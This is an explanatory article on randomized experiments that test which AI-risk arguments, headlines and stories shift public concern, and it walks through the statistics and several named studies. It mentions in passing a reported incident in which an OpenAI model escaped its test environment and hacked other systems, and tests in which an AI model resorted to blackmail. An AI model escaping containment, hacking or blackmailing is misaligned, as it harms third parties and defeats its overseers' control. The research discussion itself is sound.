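# Randomized message-testing experiments comparing AI risk arguments

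## What these experiments test and how they work

In message-testing experiments on AI risk, researchers show people different arguments, stories or headlines about the dangers of artificial intelligence and then measure how worried they are. Researchers have run a small number since 2022, most on the general public and very few on the machine learning researchers who build AI systems. Many of the messages concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Others concern nearer-term harms, such as lost jobs.

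The practical question behind this work is which message to use. Suppose you have one page with which to convince someone that advanced AI is dangerous. Which page should it be, and how would you find out? The obvious method is to show people several pages and ask which one changed their minds. But direct questions of this sort may not get accurate or truthful answers, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists. People can also admire an argument without believing its conclusion any more than before. In the poll behind AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, one participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and, in the same sitting, cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero. (P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

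Political consultants often use focus groups instead. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that moves from present problems to emerging ones and then to future ones, after sessions with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show their reaction as they hear a message. These tests help with drafting, but an experiment is needed to learn what listeners would have thought without hearing the message.

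### The arguments

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the steps in most of the existential risk arguments that researchers have tested, along with objections to them.

One argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals, without anyone working out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Developers will make the systems highly competent anyway, and because competence brings power, the systems will eventually steer the future in a direction humans do not want. Critics reply that AI need not acquire harmful goals and that competence is only one of several sources of power. A cruder version of the argument treats AI as a second species that would dominate humans through superior abilities, as humans dominate other animals. AI Impacts objects that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated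 them.

**Misuse of powerful tools.** According to this argument, AI will speed up the development of other technologies that would threaten humanity and put them within reach of more people, even if AI itself never turns against humans. The objections are that a dangerous technology can exist without anyone using it, and that weapons able to cause extinction may remain infeasible for some time even with AI's help. A related worry is that AI could give some group far more power than it has today. People who agree well enough about present-day policy might, with that much power, choose futures that most others would find catastrophic.

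The competitive pressure argument is that rivals can arrive at a result none of them wants because each one's best strategy is risky for all, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. If AI intensifies such contests, it raises the danger even when every party means well. But it is unclear whether AI will intensify or ease the world's many competitive situations. One reader of the list replied that AI could ease some of these situations by making treaties easier to verify.

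**Present harms.** These messages describe job losses, biased decisions and damage to children. Their conclusion, unlike that of the other messages, concerns harm that is happening now or soon, so a reader can accept it fully without thinking extinction any more likely. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) treats present harms and existential risk as distinct narratives. A message about jobs may therefore raise "concern about AI" without changing p(doom), so the choice of survey question matters.

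The **expert opinion** page says that the people best placed to judge the danger, including AI researchers and forecasters, take it seriously, but it doesn't explain how the harm would happen. AI Impacts puts the median estimates in such groups at roughly 0.4% to 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. The standard objection is that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

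The list also includes gradually handing decisions over to more capable systems, change too fast for people to steer, and the dangers of powerful systems whose makers do not understand how they work.

### An invented experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, a research team recruits 400 people. Page A argues that AI is risky because AI agents could have their own goals, and page B argues that it is risky because of competitive pressure. A computer randomly assigns 133 people to read page A, 133 to read page B, and 134 to read nothing, as the control group. Everyone then rates their concern about advanced AI from 1, "not at all concerned", to 5, "extremely concerned". The numbers and the ranking of the pages in this example are made up.

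Readers of page A average 3.5, readers of page B average 3.3, and the control group averages 3.2. The treatment effect is the difference between a message group and the comparison group:

- Page A: 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3 points
- Page B: 3.3 − 3.2 = 0.1 points

Whether 0.3 points is a large effect depends on how much people's answers vary to begin with, which researchers usually measure with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation here is 1.2 points, page A has an effect of 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25 standard deviations, and page B has an effect of about 0.08. Researchers convert effects this way so they can compare studies that used different scales, such as five points, seven points or percentages. An effect of 0.25 standard deviations is modest. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the average reader of page A is more worried than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if the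 page had no effect.

Luck also plays a part, since the computer may happen to give page A a few more worriers than it gives the control group. The standard error measures how far chance alone would typically move the difference:

1.2 × √(1/133 + 1/134) ≈ 0.147

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It runs from 0.01 to 0.59 points for page A and from −0.19 to 0.39 points for page B.

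The "95%" means that if the team repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Sampling* explains. It does not mean that the true effect has a 95% chance of lying between 0.01 and 0.59. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of this kind are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A safer reading is that the data fit reasonably well with any effect in that range, from almost zero to more than half a point.

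Choosing between page A and page B requires comparing them directly. The difference between them is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.49, so the experiment has not shown that A is better, even though these figures could be read as showing that A works and B does not. The same direct comparison is needed to tell whether one type of argument is more effective than another, because one message can beat the control group while its rival narrowly fails to, even when the two are about equally good.

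### Who takes part, and who reads what

The computer's lottery in this example is random assignment. It makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and every other trait, including those nobody measured, so the team can attribute later differences to the pages. Random sampling is an earlier lottery to choose whom the researchers invite. It requires every member of some population to have a known chance of selection.

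A study can have random assignment without random selection, or the reverse. If the 400 people came from a paid online panel, 0.3 points is a fair estimate of page A's effect on them, but the team would need further reasons to extend it to the whole country. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, says that random assignment supports a causal conclusion within the sample but does not settle whether the effect generalizes. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (Gates and Burns, 2022) is an example of the reverse. It surveyed randomly selected authors of machine learning papers, who rated a set of readings. Random selection helps to make the ratings typical of such authors, provided that those who reply resemble those who do not, but it cannot show what they would have thought had they read nothing.

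Even a perfect random sample of the public would include almost no machine learning researchers, so the average effect would be almost no guide to how the arguments affect them.

### Control groups and placebo messages

In the invented study, the control group read nothing. Page A's 0.3 points therefore combines the effect of its argument with the other effects of reading a page, such as spending a couple of minutes thinking about AI and perhaps guessing what the researchers hope to hear. A placebo message separates these effects because it resembles the real pages in form but makes no real case for AI risk.

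Suppose the team recruits another 133 people and gives them a page about AI in music production, the subject AI Impacts picked for its own placebo. If these readers average 3.4, then 0.2 of page A's 0.3 points came from reading any page about AI and only 0.1 from the argument. Social scientists call it priming when a stimulus brings a topic to mind before people answer a question, and priming could account for most of the apparent persuasion in this example.

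The choice of placebo matters. A page about gardening would control for the effect of reading, but not for the effect of being reminded that AI exists. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) reviewed published experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. They proposed averaging over many placebo texts instead of relying on one, and used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 of them.

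### Asking before and after

Many studies put the same question to people before and after the message, which is a pre/post design. Suppose the team had done so with its original 400 participants:

| Group | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Page B | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Control (no page) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Concern rose by 0.3 points among people who read page B and by 0.2 points among people who read nothing. Two thirds of page B's rise would therefore have happened without it, and the remaining 0.1 points could easily be due to chance. A team that had tested only page B, with no control group, would have seen just the 0.3-point rise and might well have declared the page a success.

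Concern can rise even in people who read nothing, and a textbook chapter, *One-Group Designs*, lists several causes. In a short survey, the most likely cause is the first question, which gets people thinking. If days pass between the two questions, a news story about AI can also raise concern. *Limitations of the pre-post design* describes a study in which children with language problems did better on a comprehension test after training on a computer game, but a group of untrained children improved just as much.

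Selection can produce a rise too. Suppose the team recruits only sceptics, people whose first answer was 1 or 2, with an average of 1.6. Some of them are consistently unworried, and others just gave a low answer that day. If first and second answers correlate at 0.7, the expected second average is 3.0 − 0.7 × 1.4, or about 2.0. The sceptics' average would rise by about 0.4 points even if they had been shown nothing, and that is more than page A's true effect in the example. This is called regression to the mean, and it is a particular concern when someone reports having won over sceptics.

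The "before" question is still useful when combined with random assignment, because the team can allow for where each person started. With the same correlation of 0.7, the interval for page A narrows from 0.01–0.59 to about 0.09–0.51, though the interval for A against B still just includes zero. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used this combined design. Participants answered a survey, read a randomly assigned briefing packet, and answered again. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs across six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results with substantially more precision, which eases the worry that people will stick to their first answer. A later partial replication, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, cautions that all six studies relied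 on convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers.

### Three views of what moves people

One view is that a message's effect depends mostly on its content, because some dangers are easier to picture and closer to people's own lives than others. If this is right, the same page, A or B, should have the larger effect each time the experiment is repeated, and a placebo should have little effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They hold that a message's theme matters more than the tactics of its wording, and that jobs and children are stronger themes than extinction.

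Others suspect that most of the effect comes from simply raising the topic. On this view, people seldom think about AI risk, and almost any page that makes them do so will bring out a worry they were already inclined to feel. Page A, page B and the music page should then raise worry by similar amounts compared with the control group. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts came close to this view when they found that their music placebo "looked a lot like other arguments" in its results.

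The remaining view is that researchers are a separate audience. Established researchers, meaning those who have published in machine learning, have their own standards for evidence and for whom to listen to, so a page that does well with the public may do badly with them. Gates and Burns argue that these readers need more technical, less philosophical material written by their peers. This view is compatible with either of the other two views about the public, and a proper test of it would randomly assign the same pages to readers in both audiences.

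## The view that content decides: concrete harms and vivid stories

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It drew worldwide press coverage. Two and a half years later, Trippenbach and colleagues found few signs that this and similar warnings had moved the public to act. About 60% of people told pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI, but the figure was steady, and people still ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues blame the subject of the warnings. They think most people are badly equipped to take in a message about extinction, so repeating it more forcefully will not help.

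### Why extinction may be hard to take in

Trippenbach and colleagues draw partly on terror management theory, a body of research in social psychology. According to the theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and play down whatever reminded them. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people who already work on AI safety are poor judges of this effect, because they are unusual in having been persuaded by such warnings.

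Many accounts of how AI could become dangerous also involve compounding progress, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. People underestimate compounding, even when they are educated and know about the bias. Something that doubles every month, for example, grows about 4,000-fold in a year. A scenario built on such growth feels unrealistic to someone who expects steady progress.

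Finally, people engage more readily with information they can relate to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most adults have had a job to lose or a child to worry about, whereas an AI takeover has no precedent outside films. People also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. As evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

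*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The reply is fair, but it narrows their claim. If stories about mass death can affect opinion when people remember a precedent, then the trouble with AI extinction is more that it is unfamiliar than that it is deadly, and a real incident could change that.

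All of this is inference from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. The search data are also weak support, because searches follow the news and a spike may last only as long as the coverage.

### Eighteen messages, ranked

The team surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They recruited respondents through five online panels with demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

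They used MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, a respondent sees four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and picks the most compelling and the least compelling. Suppose one question shows messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and someone picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. Jobs then ranks above the other three, and children and inequality both rank above extinction. Those two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of children and inequality unknown.

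Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 places for 18 messages. Each respondent therefore meets a given message 3.3 times on average, and the whole sample meets it about 3,500 times. The simplest score for a message is

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times out of 3,500 (invented figures), it would score 0.2. A message that people pick equally often as best and as worst scores zero. Analysts often fit a statistical model to the same choices instead of counting them. The method is attractive because a forced choice keeps the results from depending on whether people rate everything highly or are hard to please.

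| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Strong, with the least variation between messages | Strong among women and over-65s; second choice of non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Picked more often as worst | Strongest among those aged 25 to 34 |
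| Mental health | Picked more often as worst, mainly because of one message | More attention from those aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Worst or second worst in most groups; fourth among those aged 18 to 24 |

Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, though their detailed results for 18-to-24-year-olds make that summary slightly too strong. They also compared tactics. On jobs and children, messages that stated a risk did better than appeals to consensus, messages about what other people think or do, and emotional storytelling. They conclude that theme matters more than tactic, since messages about jobs and children did well whatever the tactic.

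That conclusion rests on very few sentences. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting "what's even real anymore", scored badly enough to pull down the whole theme. The other two averaged zero, so the theme's average was one third of that message's score. A better message in its place might have put mental health in the middle of the table. The survey is good evidence of how Americans rank these 18 sentences, but much weaker evidence about existential risk as a theme, because only three of the sentences represented it.

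The order does not fit the psychological explanations neatly either. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly, yet they beat messages about inequality, which is much closer to most people's daily lives. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security at the time made the weapons messages more effective. If so, the ranking partly reflects the news in October 2025.

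### Why a ranking is not persuasion

The survey did not measure whether any message changed what people believed about AI. MaxDiff scores are also purely relative. Whenever respondents pick one message as best, they must pick another as worst, so the scores average around zero however good or bad the whole set is. The scores could be the same whether all 18 messages made readers a full point more worried on a five-point scale, with the jobs messages slightly ahead, or none of them changed anyone's mind but people liked the jobs messages best.

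Adding a question about beliefs at the end would not have solved the problem, because the survey had no comparison group. It randomized only which messages appeared together on the screen. If each question drew its four messages independently from the 18, a respondent had about a 98% chance (1 − (14/18)¹⁵) of seeing a given message at least once in 15 questions, so practically everyone read about jobs, children and extinction in the same sitting.

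The survey's stated aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. People sometimes misjudge what would make them act, and there is particular reason to doubt their answers about jobs. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which warnings of early disruption to employment made workers only slightly more worried.

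Asking a different question can also change the ranking. When Clearer Thinking, a website that runs studies on reasoning and psychology, asked people to rate how much 16 issues with AI concerned them, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated clearly highest. The MaxDiff survey could not have ranked these issues because none of them was among its six themes.

It also matters who wrote the messages. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want regulation that covers catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious motive to make existential risk look weak. But Seismic had already named jobs and relationships as promising themes in a report, and people who expect a message to fail may unintentionally write a weaker one.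 The comparison would be fairer if people who believed in each theme wrote its messages.

### One victim or many

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment that gave different people different texts. It drew on the identifiable-victim effect: people tend to feel more, and offer more help, when they hear about one particular person in trouble than when they hear statistics about many.

Ward's team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that described the scale of the problem in numbers. The researchers edited the versions to match in length and tone. They then had 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read one story each and rate their concern about AI risks before and after.

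Concern rose after people read any of the stories, but the gap between the two versions is better evidence than the rise itself. Stories with an individual victim raised concern by 0.06 points more than the other version (standard error 0.03, p = 0.016). If the two versions were equally effective, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

So the gap is probably real but tiny. The invented experiment in the previous section had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If answers varied as much here, a gap of 0.06 points would be 0.05 standard deviations, and the average reader of a victim story would be more worried than about 52% of those who read the statistics. That difference might still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but someone trying to convince one reader would hardly notice it.

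Ward's team proposed that victim stories work because they are more vivid, and checked this with a mediation analysis. The idea is to split the total effect into an indirect part, which runs through vividness, and a direct part, which remains after the analysis holds vividness constant. Readers did rate the victim stories as more vivid, and the split came out as follows:

- total effect: 0.06
- through vividness: 0.04
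- remaining direct effect: 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03

They also tested whether the effect worked through readers' sense of control over the risk, but this contributed almost nothing. They described the effect as fully mediated by vividness because the direct effect was not statistically significant.

"Fully" is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.08. That range includes zero, but it also includes 0.06, the size of the total effect, so something other than vividness may still play a substantial role.

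It is also unclear whether vividness caused the concern, because the researchers controlled which version people read but not how vivid each reader found it. Readers may have called a story vivid because it frightened them. Or the victim stories may have caused more distress, which raised both the vividness ratings and the concern. Psychologists studying donations have traced the effect of such stories to distress over a single victim. To separate these explanations, a team could write vivid and dull versions of both the same victim's story and the same statistics, then randomly assign each reader one of the four versions.

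Ward's results also complicate the advice to stick to familiar harms. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only hypothetical one. The others drew on news reports. One story is weak evidence, but it suggests that a catastrophic subject can compete with familiar harms when the story is about an individual victim. Ward's team noted that extinction is harder to present this way because it would affect billions of people and has not happened to anyone. The AI therapist result in the MaxDiff survey also suggests that telling a story does not always make a message compelling.

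### Wording and substance

If vividness matters, language that gives AI human qualities might matter too, since a machine that "thinks" and "decides" is easier to picture than a set of algorithms. Critics often say such language inflates people's fears and expectations. Researchers at New York University and Boston University tested the idea in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruiting Americans without a computing background between January and May 2026.

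Most participants read a seven- or eight-page packet that neutrally explained either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each topic had a human-like version and a plain version. For example, the human-like version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". After every article, participants answered comprehension questions, and the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of nine. That left 815 people, of whom 718 had read one of these four packets.

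The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if the wording had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. A Bayes factor can therefore give positive support for "no effect", which an ordinary significance test cannot. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the data favoured no difference between the human-like and plain versions on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The evidence for language models alone was weaker. It favoured no difference on only seven outcomes and was unclear on loss of control. The study also tested only a single reading session, and years of headlines about machines that think could have a larger effect.

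Another 97 people read a packet called "Doomsday". It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report on tests in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with overwhelming evidence for the change (a Bayes factor of about 147,000), and less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The researchers conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly give theme more weight than tactic.

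However, the Doomsday results are before-and-after changes, and the researchers did not compare them with changes among readers of the neutral packets. This is a serious gap for the result on safety testing, because those questions were worded differently before and after the reading. If the later wording drew gloomier answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The result on society is more trustworthy because that question was the same both times.

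In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University ran a larger experiment that did have a control group, using a panel of Americans matched to the census. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a parallel article on the risks, and the control group read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale of AI's expected impact, the article on risks lowered the average by 0.80 points and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. An earlier experiment that used single sentences found much smaller differences, with 55% of people supporting the development of AI after a negative sentence, 59% after a positive one and 58% after neither.

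The Georgia State figures may be too high. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. If hurried readers are harder to persuade, removing them only from the article groups makes the articles look more persuasive than they are. The final groups had 877 people for the risks, 829 for the benefits and 1,330 for the control.

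Even so, the two articles moved opinion in opposite directions, which would be hard to explain if people were only reacting to a reminder that AI exists. We can't tell from the experiment which warning works best, because the alarming article covered many dangers at once.

### Does the winning message change the subject?

Even if messages about jobs raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do, the added concern may be about jobs rather than extinction. A woman who reads that AI may replace her at work could become much more worried about AI and still think it absurd that people might lose control of it.

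Trippenbach and colleagues have an answer, but it is about policy rather than belief. They argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. They accept that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. The answer is reasonable for a campaigner who wants regulation, but it offers little to someone who wants to know which argument would convince a sceptic that AI could escape human control.

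Focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026 give some support to both sides. Participants backed six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies may not need to change anyone's mind about loss of control. But Engagious also wanted to make catastrophe seem plausible. Its first script relied on warnings from AI executives and failed to do this with conservatives. The second script began with present harms, then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified and no longer saw talk of future dangers as scaremongering.

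This is what one would expect if the main weakness of AI catastrophe as a message had been its lack of a precedent, as the argument over *The Day After* implied. Mentioning present harms may also have made people more receptive. But Engagious had no control group and changed several things between the rounds, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident might have worked just as well without any mention of jobs.

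Survey answers also hint that worry about one AI problem might spread to others. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 issues and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers, so people who worry a lot about one problem with AI tend to worry about the others. That may only mean that some people are warier of AI than others, and it doesn't follow that making someone more anxious about jobs will make them more anxious about extinction. In experiments reported by Neuroscience News, Hoes and Gilardi tested the related concern that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, and found that it does not.

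General attitudes may be easier to shift than specific beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, the Doomsday readers clearly came to think worse of AI's effect on society after reading several pages about catastrophic risk, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their views about humans losing control of AI. To test whether a jobs message does better, researchers would need to give separate groups a jobs page, a loss-of-control page or a placebo, then ask everyone about both dangers.

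## The view that raising the topic matters more than the argument

On this view, much of the measured rise in concern comes from readers spending a few minutes thinking about the dangers of AI, rather than from the particular argument they read. A page about AI taking jobs and one about humans losing control of AI could both leave readers more worried, even if neither argument persuaded anyone.

The extra concern might come from being reminded of the topic, in which case reminding the same person a month later could have the same effect. It might instead come from learning that serious people worry about AI, which a person can learn only once. Or participants might guess which answers the researchers hope to hear and give those answers.

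To test this view, researchers have to compare an argument with a placebo message on the same topic, rather than with no message. If both produced the same results, that would suggest that the reasons in the argument added nothing. But it could also mean that neither text had any effect, so the ideal study has a third group that reads nothing.

### An argument about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young included a placebo in the AI Impacts poll, whose results Grace published in September 2024. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, including 500 in the main round, and called the poll "small and scrappy".

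Participants first stated how likely they thought it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and stated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It had the same introduction as the others, so its readers were told to expect an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it gave them no reason to believe this.

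In the main round, 20% of participants raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. In an earlier round that also listed counterarguments, most participants who changed their probability lowered it. Among readers of the real arguments, the average probability rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Initial answers averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

AI Impacts did not publish a significance test, so the sign test here is a new calculation from its rounded percentages. A sign test leaves out the people who did not move, and asks how often the rest would split this unevenly if each were equally likely to go up or down. Out of 500 people, 100 went up and 75 went down. Chance would send 87.5 each way on average, with a standard deviation of √175 / 2, or about 6.6:

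z = (100 − 87.5 − 0.5) / 6.6 ≈ 1.8

(The 0.5 is a standard correction for counting whole people.) A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, though the exact figure could be between about 3% and 13% because the published percentages are rounded. The poll is weak evidence that the texts raised anyone's p(doom), and even weaker evidence about how the texts compare with one another.

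The texts ranked roughly as follows:

| Effect on p(doom) | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Largest | People with different values gaining great power; dangerous tools; change too fast to steer |
| Middle | AI as a second species; competent AI with harmful goals; handing decisions over to AI |
| Smallest | AI systems nobody understands; AI's large impacts; competitive pressure; music (third from last); expert opinion (last) |

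The music text did better on compellingness, ranking third, although every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Grace called the result "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise.

The placebo's compellingness rating is a poor guide to its effect on concern about AI risk, because a participant could reasonably have found it compelling that AI will contribute to music while seeing no danger in that. The probabilities are a better guide, and there eight of the ten real arguments beat the placebo. But if all eleven texts were equally effective, the placebo would still have a 3 in 11 chance (27%) of landing in the bottom three.

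The poll was also too small to rank the texts reliably. If the 500 people were spread evenly, about 45 read each text. Overall, the share of readers who went up exceeded the share who went down by 5 percentage points. By a rough calculation, two texts would have to differ by about 24 points on this measure before luck became an unlikely explanation.

The arguments that Grace and Young found weakest also came out roughly weakest in the poll, which counts against the view that the arguments are interchangeable. They started the poll because they wondered whether this would happen. If only raising the topic mattered, their judgement should not have predicted the results. Length may be part of the explanation, though. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the arguments from large impacts, competitive pressure and expert opinion have only two steps each, while the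 other seven have three or four. The three short arguments all finished near the bottom.

The poll also asked everyone to state a probability of human extinction or disempowerment before reading anything, which raises the topic very directly. A larger sample would not fix this problem. If a reminder of the topic increases concern, the first answer probably already reflected much of that increase. The rise of 1.3 points measures only the change after that answer, so it is weak evidence about the effect of raising the topic. Grace and Young could have tested this effect by leaving out the first question for half of the participants.

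### Neutral reading as a placebo

The data behind *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* allow a better comparison of argument with placebo. The researchers analysed participants who read the Doomsday packet separately from those who read the neutral packets on language models and recommendation systems. But the packets were randomly assigned, and the neutral readers also spent the session reading about AI, so they can serve as a placebo group.

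The table gives the average change, on five-point scales, between the surveys taken before and after the reading. The figures are newly calculated from the published averages and combine the two versions of each neutral packet.

| Packet | Favourable view of AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing | Belief that humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday (97 readers) | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
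| Language models (337) | +0.13 | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| Recommendation systems (381) | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.72 |

The first column counts against the view that raising the topic is enough. Neutral reading about AI made people slightly more favourable towards it, while the Doomsday packet made them clearly less so, a difference of about half a point. Some of that gap may be due to the neutral packets, which included company material about useful products. Even so, merely reminding people that AI exists would not move them in opposite directions.

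The second column also shows that the reworded questions on safety testing did not lower confidence by themselves, because confidence rose among the neutral readers, who answered the same questions. Relative to the neutral readers, the Doomsday readers' confidence in testing fell by about half a point.

The second survey's statements about loss of control were more extreme than the first's, for example that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI systems off, and agreement fell in every group. Because the statements changed, only the differences between groups are informative. Agreement fell by 0.58 points less among Doomsday readers than among people who read about recommendation systems, which suggests that the Doomsday packet made people more worried about losing control. But it also fell by 0.37 points less among people who read the neutral account of language models, so nearly two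 thirds of the packet's apparent effect also appeared in people who had read no warning.

That result is weaker evidence for the power of raising the topic than it looks, because the language-model packet was not a true placebo on this question. It included an article about how nobody fully understands why large language models work, and one of the three statements in the second survey was that AI systems may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. The packet may have been neutral in tone, but its readers had, in effect, just read the case for agreeing with that statement.

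The estimated effect of the Doomsday packet on fear of losing control is therefore 0.21 or 0.58 points, depending on which neutral packet serves as the placebo. Porter and Velez proposed averaging over many placebo texts because of this problem. The comprehension test also removed 16% of those who read about language models but only 3% of Doomsday readers, so the remaining groups may differ slightly in how carefully they read.

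*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a small experiment in which AI experts read either a warning or a baseline article that did not mention existential risk. The shifts were slight and similar in both cases.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest experiments on the other side of the argument, recruiting 10,800 people for three studies in 2024. The February study had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May study had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June study had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one study.

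Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of introductory text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

They also preregistered the studies, which means that they put their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. There were 69 hypotheses, and testing so many creates a problem. If none of them were true and each faced the usual 5% threshold, three or four would still pass by luck. Hoes and Gilardi therefore report adjusted p-values, which set a higher bar to allow for the number of tests. The existential headlines had these effects:

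| Belief | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
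| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about catastrophe raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point in two separate samples. The same headlines had smaller or inconsistent effects on beliefs about immediate harms. If the headlines had worked only by bringing AI's dangers to mind, both kinds of belief should have risen by about the same amount.

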